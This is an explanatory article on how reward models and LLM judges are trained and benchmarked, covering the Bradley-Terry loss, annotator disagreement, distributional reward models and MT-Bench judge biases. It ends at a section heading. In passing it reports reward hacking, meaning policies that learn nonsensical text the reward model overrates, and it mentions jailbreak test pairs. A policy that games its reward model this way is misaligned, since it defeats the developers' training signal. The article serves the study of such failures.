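# Benchmarks that test reward models by category of capability

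## How reward models work and how they are usually checked

A reward model scores a reply to a prompt, and the score is meant to track the reply's quality. Developers of large language models use these scores late in training, when a model can already write fluent text but must still learn to write the replies people want. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare replies and a reward model learns to predict their choices. The language model, called the policy at this stage, then trains to earn high scores from the reward model.

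Mistakes in the reward model matter because the policy trains on them. Developers usually check a reward model by counting how often it agrees with human labels held out of its training data. Since 2024, researchers have also built benchmarks from pairs of replies in which one is better for a known reason. For example, a pair might contain a correct program and the same program with a bug. The researchers sort these pairs by capability, such as reasoning or factuality.

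### From comparisons to scores

Lambert's online textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the core problem of RLHF as developers' inability to specify what people want precisely enough to train on it. Developers therefore collect preferences and train on those. People also often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians.

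Most commonly, an annotator reads a prompt and two replies and picks the better one, but some projects use other formats. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) lists projects in which annotators ranked a whole group of replies, and one in which they rated six or more replies from 1 to 5 and then ranked them all. Whatever the format, developers often reduce the results to preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt and two replies, one labelled chosen and the other rejected, with no record of how strongly the annotator preferred the chosen one.

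Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a dataset of preferences from 1,500 people in 75 countries. A user asked who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL's reply was just "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4's reply named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change and recommended checking a recent source. The annotator preferred GPT-4's reply, presumably because it was right. But that reply was also longer and more careful, and the label records only the choice, not the reason for it, so a reward model that learned to prefer longer replies would fit this pair perfectly.

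To turn pairs into scores, developers usually assume a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r_A and r_B for the scores of two replies to the same prompt. The Bradley-Terry model then gives the probability that an annotator prefers A:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Dividing the top and bottom by the first exponential gives the second form. If the scores are 2.0 and 1.0, the gap is 1.0 and σ(1.0) is 0.73, so the reward model in effect predicts that an annotator will pick the first reply 73% of the time. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

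Training looks for the parameters that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. In practice that means minimising a loss, averaged over all the preference pairs:

$$L = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

If the annotator chose the reply that scored 2.0, the loss on that pair is 0.31. If the annotator chose the other one, it is 1.31. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, the paper that introduced the benchmark RewardBench, write the loss as log(1 + e^(r_rejected − r_chosen)), which is the same quantity, as Lambert shows in *Lecture 2* of his course on RLHF. (The 2023 paper prints this second form with the two scores swapped. That must be a slip, since minimising it would teach the model to prefer the rejected replies.)

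The strength of a pair's effect on the scores during training equals one minus the probability that the model already assigns to the recorded choice. It is 0.27 for a pair with a gap of 1.0 in the right direction and close to zero for a pair with a gap of 4. The pairs that the model gets badly wrong therefore have the strongest effect. Some of those are hard cases worth learning and some are labelling errors, but the loss treats both the same way.

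The loss depends only on the gap between the scores of two replies to the same prompt, so the scores have no fixed zero. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same loss as 2.0 and 1.0, and a reward model could add a different constant to the scores for each prompt without changing its loss. A score of 2.0 for a recipe and 1.0 for a piece of legal advice is therefore no evidence that the recipe is the better reply. The training data determines only how replies to the same prompt compare, and most reward model benchmarks use those comparisons.

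Developers have tried to make the loss account for the strength of each preference. For Llama 2, Meta subtracted a margin from the difference between the two replies' scores, so that the reward model had to score them further apart when the preference was strong. According to Lambert, Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements at scale.

### What counts as a reward model, and what people do with one

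The classic reward model is a classifier that outputs a single number. To build one, developers copy a language model, replace its final next-word prediction layer with a linear layer that has one output, and train the result on preference pairs with the loss above. The score comes from the end of the reply, once the model has processed all of it.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a training method that skips the separate reward model and adjusts the policy on the preference pairs directly. A reward is still implicit in the result. Write π(y|x) for the probability that the trained policy gives to reply y on prompt x, and π_ref(y|x) for the probability under the model from which training started:

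$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Here β is a constant set in training, and Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in a comparison of two replies to the same prompt. The more training raised a reply's probability, the higher the reply scores. Anyone who has a DPO-trained chat model and the model it was trained from can therefore use them as a reward model, even if the chat model's developers didn't intend that use.

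An LLM judge is a language model prompted to grade replies or pick the better one. It doesn't need training on preference pairs, though some developers add it. The prompt affects how well a judge performs. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested every judge with two prompts, one to pick the best of four replies and one to rate each reply separately, and reported each model's better result.

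Developers use reward models in two main ways. One is best-of-N selection, in which they sample N replies from the policy and keep the one with the highest score. This does not change the policy. A larger N makes the batch more likely to contain a strong reply, but also more likely to contain a poor reply that the reward model overrates.

RLHF does change the policy. The usual algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), samples replies, scores them and shifts the policy towards the high-scoring ones in small, limited steps. The target is

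$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x, y)\,] - \tau \, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where the second term, the KL penalty, grows as the policy's replies drift away from those of the reference model, and τ sets how much that drift costs. The penalty does real work. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that without it language models often learn to output nonsensical text that the reward model scores highly.

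For mathematics and code, a program that checks the answer can replace the reward model. Liu and colleagues treat such programs as a complement to RLHF, because the checkers work only where an answer can be right or wrong and cannot assess helpfulness or tone.

### Held-out agreement and ranking accuracy

The developer sets aside some preference pairs and trains the reward model on the rest. Held-out agreement is the share of the pairs set aside in which the model gives the chosen reply the higher score.

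Ranking accuracy is the share of test items on which the chosen reply scores above every rejected one. With two replies per item, it is calculated the same way as held-out agreement, but the items can come from any source, including people who wrote them for testing. A model that scores at random gets 50% with two replies and 25% with four. Results in one format can't be converted to the other, because a reward model that orders 80% of chosen-rejected pairs correctly could get anywhere from 40% to 80% on items with one chosen and three rejected replies, depending on how often its mistakes fall on the same items. Ranking accuracy and held-out agreement both ignore the size of the gap between scores, so 2.0 against 1.99 counts as a full success.

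Reward models in three RLHF papers from OpenAI and Anthropic seem to have agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. In 2023, Lambert and colleagues cited these papers to put agreement between reward models and people at roughly 60 to 75%, compared with 50% by chance. Casper and colleagues used the same papers to report that annotators agreed with each other or with the researchers 63 to 77% of the time. The ranges pool different tasks, so the comparison is only approximate.

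Agreement with held-out labels is hard to interpret because annotators disagree with each other. In the RewardBench paper, Lambert and colleagues put the ceiling on accuracy for the older test sets at 60 to 70% for this reason. A reward model that scores 68% might have learned nearly everything that can be learned from the labels, or it might have learned to favour long, confidently phrased responses, which would give the correct choice on many of the same pairs. The held-out pairs come from the same annotators, prompts and language models as the training pairs, so a shortcut that works in training usually works in the test too. The score also doesn't show whether the errors come from careless labels or from hidden context, meaning anything that affected a label but is not given to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity.

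A reward model that agrees well with the preference data may still be inaccurate on the replies it scores during optimisation. Liu and colleagues stress that optimisation moves the policy towards whatever the reward model scores highest, which may include replies that were rare or absent in that data.

An alternative is to train a policy on the reward model and evaluate the policy's outputs. Developers do this routinely, and Casper and colleagues describe it as the typical way to evaluate a reward model. It takes a lot of compute, and the results are noisy and also depend on the choice of algorithm, the amount of compute and other settings. Casper and colleagues also object that the people who judge the final policy supply the same kind of signal, human approval, that trained the reward model, a problem that more compute would not fix. Annotators who prefer confident but false answers when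 they label the pairs will probably prefer them again when they grade the policy's outputs.

### The 2023 proposal

In a 2023 paper, Nathan Lambert, Thomas Krendl Gilbert and Tom Zick proposed testing reward models on constructed examples, category by category. Most of the paper is a history of how economists, philosophers and control engineers came to treat preferences as quantities. The proposal takes up one paragraph in a short section on solutions, with no dataset or experiment.

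Lambert and colleagues object that the standard practice of testing on held-out data does not control for the complexity of the dataset. A preference dataset mixes easy prompts with hard ones and matters of fact with matters of taste, and a single percentage averages over all of them. Lambert and colleagues also say that the practice does not encourage "cross-intuition comparisons", a phrase they don't define but which probably means comparing different people's sense of what is better. They think the score is unlikely to reveal conflicts that arise from pooling the labels of many individuals or contexts.

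This led to a call for more controlled examples, to test whether reward models can do their job of telling better text from worse. A controlled pair, as the term has since been used, is a preference pair built so that one reply is better for a known, checkable reason. If a reward model fails on such a pair, an annotator's fatigue or unusual tastes can't explain the failure. For example, a second version of the PRISM pair about South Africa, in which the wrong answer was the long and careful one, would have shown whether a reward model was scoring replies on accuracy or style.

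The paper names categories including reasoning, generation ability and factuality. Earlier, it motivates the use of categories with two questions: whether a reward model should treat instructions about healthcare the same as instructions about food choices, and whether agreement rates could be broken down by type of task, since averaging can flatten the beliefs of under-represented groups.

They base their proposal on MT-Bench, a benchmark that tests language models on multi-turn conversations across several categories. Academic language benchmarks had proved incomplete for chat models such as GPT-4, and researchers had responded with tests closer to how people use those models. They propose that reward models also be tested "in a manner analogous to their use". The one existing example they cite is a 2023 consistency benchmark by Shen and colleagues, which tests whether a reward model's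 score stays the same when the wording of a text changes but its meaning does not. For safety, they suggest comparing the scores of potentially harmful texts with those of neutral ones, and searching for odd strings that get unexpectedly high or low scores, because a policy might also find those strings during training.

Reward model benchmarks are only loosely analogous to MT-Bench, which tests chat models. A chat model can be tested with questions alone, but a reward model outputs only a score, so the builders of its test must also supply the replies and decide in advance which is better. Those replies are fixed, whereas in RLHF the reward model scores replies from a policy that changes as it is trained to score higher. A test made of fixed pairs more closely resembles best-of-N selection, where the policy does not change.

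The larger difficulty is that controlled pairs answer only one of the paragraph's two complaints. They deal well with not knowing why a label came out as it did. They do much less about conflict between annotators, because building a clean pair means choosing a case on which sensible people would agree, such as a working program against one with a bug. RewardBench, which Lambert and Zick both co-wrote, put much of the plan into practice about five months later, but a high score on pairs of that kind doesn't show how a reward model handles a prompt on which its annotators were split.

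## What an agreement score hides when annotators disagree

Suppose the choice between replies depends on facts in half the pairs of a held-out test set and on values in the other half. On each factual pair, 95% of annotators pick the correct reply and 5% pick the wrong one by mistake. On each value pair, such as a blunt answer and a gentle one, annotators split 60 to 40. The test uses one randomly chosen annotator's label for each pair. A reward model can reach an expected agreement of at most 77.5%, by always choosing the majority's reply.

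| Reward model | Factual pairs | Value pairs | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sides with the majority every time | 95% | 60% | 77.5% |
| Right on every fact, guesses on values | 95% | 50% | 72.5% |
| Wrong on a tenth of the facts, sides with the majority on values | 86% | 60% | 73% |

The model that gets a tenth of the facts wrong scores higher than the one that gets them all right. A larger test set would only make the developer more confident in that ranking. Separate scores for each category would reveal the factual errors, which is a large part of the argument for the tests that Lambert and colleagues proposed in 2023. These scores would not show whether 60% on the value pairs is a good result, since the model got it by always choosing the answer that the larger group of annotators preferred.

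The ceiling of 77.5% is also higher than the rate at which annotators agree with each other. Two annotators drawn at random would agree on 90.5% of the factual pairs and 52% of the value pairs, or about 71% overall. A reward model can agree with people more often than they agree among themselves, so rates of agreement between annotators, like the 63 to 77% that Casper and colleagues reported, are not upper limits on a reward model's score. To estimate the ceiling, a developer needs several labels for each pair.

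### How training combines conflicting preferences

Disagreement also affects what a reward model learns. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for influences on a label that are not part of the reward model's input. These include the annotator's identity, the objective the annotator was told to apply, and random lapses of judgement.

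Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a reward model trained with the standard Bradley-Terry loss on such data ranks replies by Borda count, a voting rule. A reply's Borda count is the average share of annotators who prefer it to each alternative. The proof assumes that the set of replies is finite, data is unlimited and every pair is equally likely to be compared. It also assumes that the model can give any score to any reply, but a real reward model is a neural network whose scores for similar texts are linked.

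Say that 60% of annotators rank three replies A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Adding up each reply's share of wins against the other two gives:

- A: 0.6 against B and 0.6 against C, total 1.2
- B: 0.4 against A and 1.0 against C, total 1.4
- C: 0.4 against A and 0 against B, total 0.4

The fitted model puts B first, although 60% of annotators prefer A to B. The reason lies in the condition that holds where the loss is lowest. Leaving aside any penalty on large scores, for every reply *a*,

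$$\sum_{c \neq a} \sigma(r_a - r_c) = \sum_{c \neq a} p(a, c)$$

where p(a, c) is the share of annotators who prefer *a* to *c*. The wins that the model predicts for each reply must add up to the wins in the data, but the individual comparisons need not match. Solving for the scores gives about 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C. The model then predicts that 58% of annotators prefer B to A, when the true figure is 40%. It agrees with 67% of the labels, while simply ordering the replies A, B, C would agree with 73%. So even unlimited data does not guarantee that the standard loss reaches the agreement ceiling.

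B is a defensible winner, since nobody ranks it last and 40% of annotators rank A last. Oddly, though, B wins only because C is in the data, even though every annotator ranks C below B. Without C, A would win by 60 to 40, so the order of A and B depends on which other replies the developer happened to sample. When annotators compare only two replies to each prompt, Borda count reduces to a majority vote. Any more complicated effects would then have to come from how the network generalizes from one prompt to another, which the theorem does not cover.

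Borda count also does not account for how strongly people hold their preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot trained on feedback from its customers, most of whom have high incomes. The high-income customers slightly prefer replies that leave out the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The poorer students badly need that information, but they are outnumbered, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less.

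When annotators disagree, no algorithm can always tell from comparisons alone which reply is better on average. Suppose everyone values reply A at 0, while half the annotators value reply B at 3 and half at −1, so B is better on average. If those values were instead 1 and −3, B would be worse on average. The labels split 50 to 50 in both cases, so an algorithm that sees only the labels must give the same answer for both.

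The paper also shows that disagreement can average out. If hidden context amounts to independent random noise that is equally strong for every reply, then under mild conditions the learned order of replies matches the order of their average values.

Voting theorists have long known that Borda count can also reward dishonesty, and Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators have the same incentive to misreport their preferences. In the example above, the 60% who want A to win could claim to prefer C to B. B's total would fall from 1.4 to 0.8, C's would rise to 1.0, and A would win with 1.2. A would win even if only slightly more than a third of that group did this. The paper has no evidence that paid annotators behave this way. The incentive matters more when the feedback comes from users with a stake in the outcome.

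### Predicting a spread of scores

As a remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning, in which the reward model outputs a range of possible scores for each reply. One version outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and training fits the probability

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The other version, called categorical, assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced scores. A wide spread is meant to flag a reply whose value depends on hidden context. Unlike ordinary statistical uncertainty, it should not vanish as the data grows.

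The researchers tested the idea on HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which some annotators chose the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one. A reward model trained on both parts gets no information about which objective lay behind a label. They then collected 187 pairs of replies to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. Each pair had one safe reply and one harmful one.

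| Reward model | Training labels | Harmful reply scored higher | Agreement with helpfulness labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Categorical, using the mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, using the 1st percentile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last two rows show the same trained model. Ranking replies by the mean of the predicted distribution favours the harmful reply in 32.1% of pairs, while ranking by a value near the bottom of the distribution reduces this to 13.4%. Agreement with the helpfulness labels is 66.2% either way, so it doesn't reflect the difference. For the version that predicts a mean and standard deviation, the rate fell less, from 30.5% to 20.3%. At 20.3%, it favours the harmful reply in only nine fewer pairs than the standard model trained on both objectives.

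The distributional models' scores also reflected the conflict in the data as a whole. The researchers calculated the share of total variation in scores that came from differences between replies rather than from the spread within each reply's distribution. For the version with a mean and standard deviation, this share was 0.89 on the helpfulness data and 0.77 on the harmlessness data, but 0.53 on the two combined.

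However, the researchers had to strengthen the conflict to get a clean test. With the original labels, the reward models could predict from the prompt which objective applied, because most prompts in the harmlessness part were attempts to provoke bad behaviour. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data under the opposite objective. The experiment shows that the method can detect a large, deliberately introduced conflict between two objectives, but disagreement between people over ordinary requests is a harder test.

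### What annotators disagree about

In *Diverging Preferences* (2025, first released in 2024), Zhang, Wang and colleagues studied the individual annotators' labels from two datasets whose public versions had combined each pair's labels into one. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs, each labelled by four annotators. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five annotators rated each reply's helpfulness from 1 to 5.

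A pair counted as contested if annotators favoured different replies and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs were contested. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each reply had at least one annotator who thought it was significantly better.

The researchers then read samples of contested pairs and sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories, allowing more than one per pair. Length was the most common cause, at 38% in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Formatting was a cause in 20% and 32%, and prompts open to more than one reading in 20% and 22%. Factual and other errors in the replies contributed to 14% and 24%. Annotators also disagreed over refusals, including cases where both replies refused but in different ways. The researchers concluded that individual taste,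 rather than annotator error, explained most of the disagreement.

These are the researchers' own interpretations, and a difference in length doesn't prove that length caused the annotators to disagree. The three researchers who sorted a fresh sample of 50 pairs from each dataset agreed only moderately (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was just under 0.6). The broad finding that style matters a great deal seems more reliable than the exact percentages.

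Reward models' scores largely did not reflect that these pairs were contested. One model, trained on combined HelpSteer2 ratings, scored the two replies 1.57 points apart on average when annotators agreed on a winner, compared with 1.22 on contested pairs and 1.34 on the most strongly contested ones. The average gap was 0.86 when most annotators called the pair a tie.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a small gap between scores could identify the strongly contested pairs. They used AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a random contested pair as more contested than a random agreed one, so 0.5 is chance. Every ordinary reward model they tried scored between 0.40 and 0.49. Training on every annotator's label instead of the majority label did not help.

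The distributional approach did better, but only after changes. The original method of Siththaranjan and colleagues had an AUROC of 0.55 on MultiPref and 0.57 on HelpSteer2, and it agreed with 53% and 57% of annotators' labels, against 64 to 68% for the ordinary models. Zhang and colleagues added information about ties and the strength of each preference, and accounted for annotators' tendency to rate similar replies similarly. On MultiPref, their version agreed with 66.4% of labels and had an AUROC of 0.615, while a standard model trained on majority labels agreed with 66.3% and had an AUROC of 0.458. The two models' agreement scores are almost identical, but only Zhang and colleagues' version was better than chance at identifying which pairs divide annotators.

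On MultiPref, LLM judges behaved much like ordinary reward models. A judge named a winner in 74% of contested pairs and 73% of agreed ones, though on HelpSteer2 it did so somewhat less often for contested pairs. Zhang and colleagues recommend that general benchmarks using LLM judges keep only the items on which people agree. This makes scores easier to interpret but leaves the handling of disagreement untested. Some later benchmarks address this gap by specifying the user.

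*Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) supports the distributional idea but also shows its limits. It reports that repeated human ratings often fall into separate, opposed groups, which a single normal distribution cannot represent because it has only one peak. The paper's model can output a distribution with several peaks, and it did so more often on examples where people disagreed more. But HelpSteer2 has only three to five ratings per reply, so an apparent split in any single case may be due to chance.

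A more basic problem is that preference pairs don't determine the spread. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out that doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves all the predicted preferences unchanged. Since annotators compare only replies to the same prompt, the multiplier could even differ from prompt to prompt. A pessimistic ranking of two replies to one prompt would not change, because both scores would be multiplied by the same number, but a claim that one prompt is more divisive than another would no longer be reliable.

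Fang and colleagues address this by adding two labels for individual replies, one for whether the reply clears a low threshold for quality and one for whether it clears a high threshold. They report better reward models and better results in later training on four datasets with split preferences. But the extra labels in their experiments came from other reward models or LLM judges, so any bias in those could carry over.

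### When low agreement means a close call

Annotators may also split because the two replies are about equally good. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, examined this in summarization, using comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had released in 2020. Annotators split 11 to 11 on one pair of summaries and voted 22 to 0 on another, in which one summary was clearly better.

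Gooding and Mansoor trained four reward models on 2,000 comparisons each. One training set had the highest annotator agreement available, one had the lowest, one had a deliberate spread of agreement levels, and one was a random sample. On 1,267 randomly chosen test comparisons, the model trained on the spread was the most accurate, and the one trained on low agreement was clearly the worst. They suggest that a model learns mostly obvious differences from unanimous pairs and also needs some of the harder cases.

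A developer who chose by test accuracy alone would have picked a model that tracked factual consistency less well than another. The researchers compared the models' scores with expert ratings of other summaries, using a rank correlation in which 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The model trained on the spread had the highest correlation with coherence, at 0.54, and with relevance, at 0.74. For factual consistency with the source text, its correlation was only 0.35, compared with 0.75 for the model trained on high agreement.

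That contrast comes from one task and small training sets. The paper acknowledges that the random sample had nearly the same mix of agreement levels as the sample deliberately spread across them, yet the model trained on the random sample scored 0.69 on factual consistency. Some of the difference between 0.35 and 0.75 may therefore come from which 2,000 comparisons happened to be chosen.

When the researchers used the reward models to train a small summarizer, the reward model trained on pairs with a range of agreement levels again gave the best results, and the one trained on low-agreement pairs gave the worst, as measured by word overlap with reference summaries. Contested pairs were useful in a mixture but were poor training data on their own.

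### Error or lasting disagreement?

The more traditional view is that much of this disagreement is error, which enough labels will average out. Some good evidence supports this. Gooding and Mansoor report that researchers in the project by Stiennon and colleagues agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest, but on about 95% after discussion. Discussion can correct oversights, but it can also lead people to defer to whoever argues best.

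Better instructions also help. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a benchmark for reward models that handle images, told annotators to look for omissions as well as errors and to focus on major ones. The rate of unanimous judgements on whether a reply was correct rose from 0.61 to 0.75. This rise didn't require any change in the annotators' values, so part of the original disagreement must have come from the task description.

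Some estimates of label error are very high. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) flags 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF as noise. Since that dataset combines two objectives, some of the flagged labels might be sensible judgements under the other objective. The paper also reports that errors cluster on complex or ambiguous prompts, whereas the reassuring theorem requires evenly spread noise.

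Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that when each annotator gives a single anonymous label, an even split between two replies fits at least three situations. Every annotator might be choosing at random, half might firmly prefer one reply and half the other, or all of them might have called it a tie if the form had allowed it. Collecting more labels of the same kind would never distinguish these situations.

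Asking the same people again would. If choices are coded as +1 and −1, and τ is the variance between annotators' long-run average choices, then

$$P(\text{two annotators differ}) - P(\text{one annotator differs from their earlier choice}) = \frac{\tau}{2}$$

When annotators split 60 to 40 on a value pair, two chosen at random will disagree 48% of the time, whatever the cause. Showing the pair to the same annotators again gives a second rate, how often they contradict themselves, which can be subtracted from the first. If the split reflects firm preferences, nobody changes their answer and the difference is 48 percentage points. If every annotator independently has a 60% chance of choosing the first reply each time, they also contradict themselves 48% of the time and the difference is zero. An option to call a tie or abstain identifies the remaining case. Saravanan and colleagues tested the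 method only on synthetic data.

Annotators sometimes contradict themselves. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compared the scores that the same person gave to similar content. In PRISM, where some prompts and replies came up more than once, 20% of the closely matched pairs got scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, nobody rated the same prompt twice, so the researchers looked for prompts with similar meanings. For the three pairs of prompts they judged equivalent, scores differed by more than 15 points in 29% of comparisons. Some annotators seem to have had no settled opinion, which counts against treating every disagreement between annotators as a clash of values.

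Annotators' errors do not necessarily cancel out. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average, and removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency makes the labels more lenient. The scale could explain part of this pattern, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The paper also leaves open whether removing highly inconsistent annotators would produce a better reward model.

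The answer affects how to interpret the 60% on value pairs in the opening example. If those splits are random error around a right answer, the model that sides with the majority has learned something about that answer, and its slightly higher total may be deserved. If the splits reflect lasting differences between people, the model has learned which group was larger. Most widely used preference datasets can't be used to tell these cases apart, because the same person rarely rates the same output twice. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that repeating even a small subset of items would help, and would cost far less than relabelling a whole dataset.

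## Tests of LLM judges against human verdicts and known answers

Human comparisons are slow and expensive to collect, so since 2023 developers have increasingly used language models instead. Whether an LLM judge is good enough depends on its task. A developer might use it to pick the reply that people would prefer, the reply that is correct, or the stronger of two language models. In the last case, errors on single replies matter less, as long as they average out.

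An LLM judge can be good at matching human verdicts but bad at picking the response known to be better, or the reverse, and different benchmarks test each. MT-Bench compares judges' verdicts with people's. LLMBar and JudgeBench use pairs of responses in which the better one is already known. These pairs can also test reward models, and RewardBench reuses items from MT-Bench and LLMBar. Arena-Hard ranks language models, and its paper proposes a way to measure how clearly a benchmark separates them.

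### The reply that people prefer

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MT-Bench, on which Lambert and colleagues modelled their 2023 proposal. Multiple-choice tests of knowledge barely distinguished chat assistants from the raw language models they were built from, although people strongly preferred the assistants. On one such test, MMLU, the raw model LLaMA-13B scored 47.0% and Vicuna-13B, a chat assistant built from it, scored 52.1%. On MT-Bench, LLaMA-13B scored 2.61 out of 10 and Vicuna-13B scored 6.39.

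The benchmark has 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories: writing, roleplay, extraction, reasoning, mathematics, coding, science and technology, and the humanities and social sciences. Every question has a second turn that builds on the first. One writing question asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A.

Zheng and colleagues had judges grade the answers in two main ways. In single-answer grading, the judge sees one model's answer and scores it out of 10. A model's result is its average score over 160 turns. In pairwise grading, the judge sees two models' answers to the same question and picks the better one or calls a tie. Pairwise grading can reveal differences too small to change a score out of 10, but the number of pairs grows quickly, from 15 for six models to 1,770 for sixty. Single-answer grading needs fewer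 judgments when there are many models, though its scores may shift if developers replace the judge.

To compare GPT-4's verdicts with people's, the researchers collected answers from six models, from LLaMA-13B to GPT-4 itself. They recruited 58 people, mostly graduate students, who each judged at least 20 questions and together cast about 3,000 votes. They measured agreement as the chance that two randomly chosen judges, such as GPT-4 and one person or two people, give the same verdict on a random question.

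| | GPT-4 and a person | Two people | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First turn, with ties | 66% | 63% | 33% |
| First turn, without ties | 85% | 81% | 50% |
| Second turn, with ties | 66% | 67% | 33% |
| Second turn, without ties | 85% | 82% | 50% |

The main claim of "Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" is that GPT-4 agrees with people more than 80% of the time. This figure excludes ties, which leaves 859 of 1,343 votes on the first turn. The paper counts a pair as a tie if GPT-4's verdict changed when the researchers swapped the two answers, so the figure excludes those pairs too.

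In three of the four rows, GPT-4 agreed with individual people slightly more often than people agreed with each other. A judge can get this result by choosing the majority verdict, as in the earlier example with factual and value pairs, so it doesn't show that GPT-4 is a better judge than a person.

When someone's vote differed from GPT-4's, the researchers showed that person GPT-4's explanation. People called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. Some had probably missed an error, but a fluent explanation can also persuade someone whose vote was right. The experiment had no known answers to check the votes against, so we can't tell how often that happened.

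Agreement with people also does little to distinguish good judges from weaker ones. The same paper introduced Chatbot Arena, a website where users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. On a sample of 3,000 votes, GPT-4 agreed with users 87% of the time when ties were left out, compared with 84% for Claude-v1 and 83% for GPT-3.5. The judges differed more in how often they picked a winner. With ties included, GPT-4 agreed with users 64% of the time, while the other two did so 53 to 54% of the time, largely because their verdicts more often depended on the order of the answers.

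### Biases towards position, length and a judge's own answers

Zheng and colleagues measured the effect of answer order. For each first-turn question, they sampled two similar answers from GPT-3.5 and had each judge compare them in both orders. To test the effect of length, they took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword the list items without adding information, and put the reworded items before the originals. A judge failed if it preferred the padded answer.

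| Judge | Same verdict in both orders | Favoured whichever came first | Favoured whichever came second | Preferred the padded answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% | 8.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% | 91.3% |
| Claude-v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% | 91.3% |

The position test is hard, since even a person might see little difference in quality between two samples from the same model. It also mixes the effect of position with that of labels. When the researchers renamed the two assistants in the prompt, Claude-v1's consistency rose to 56.2%, so part of its apparent bias toward the first answer was a bias toward the name "Assistant A".

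The simplest remedy for position bias is to ask the judge twice, swapping the order of the answers, and count a win only if both verdicts agree. With enough questions, a developer can instead randomize the order and let the bias average out. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised GPT-4's consistency from 65.0% to 77.5%, but it made each call four times as expensive and may not have made the verdicts more accurate.

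Zheng and colleagues couldn't tell whether LLM judges favour their own answers. GPT-4 gave its own answers a 10% higher win rate than people did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a 25% higher one. But both also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. A proper test would be difficult because it would require rewriting one model's answer in another model's style without making it better or worse.

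Evidence from 2026 is also mixed. *FrontierFinance* (2026), a benchmark of long financial tasks, leaves Claude Sonnet 4.6 out of one of its main comparisons because the judge built on that model showed significant bias towards its own work. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) used three small judges, one from each developer, to score the answers that GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview gave to 615 business questions. All three judges ranked the models in the same order, with almost identical relative differences in score. Any self-preference was too small to change the result, although the judges could still share a bias towards the same model.

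The financial benchmark also shows that a judge can be biased towards AI output in general. Its judge consistently scored the models' work higher than human experts did. A detailed rubric raised the correlation between the judge's scores and the experts' from 0.20 to 0.62, but its scores were still too high.

### The reply that is correct

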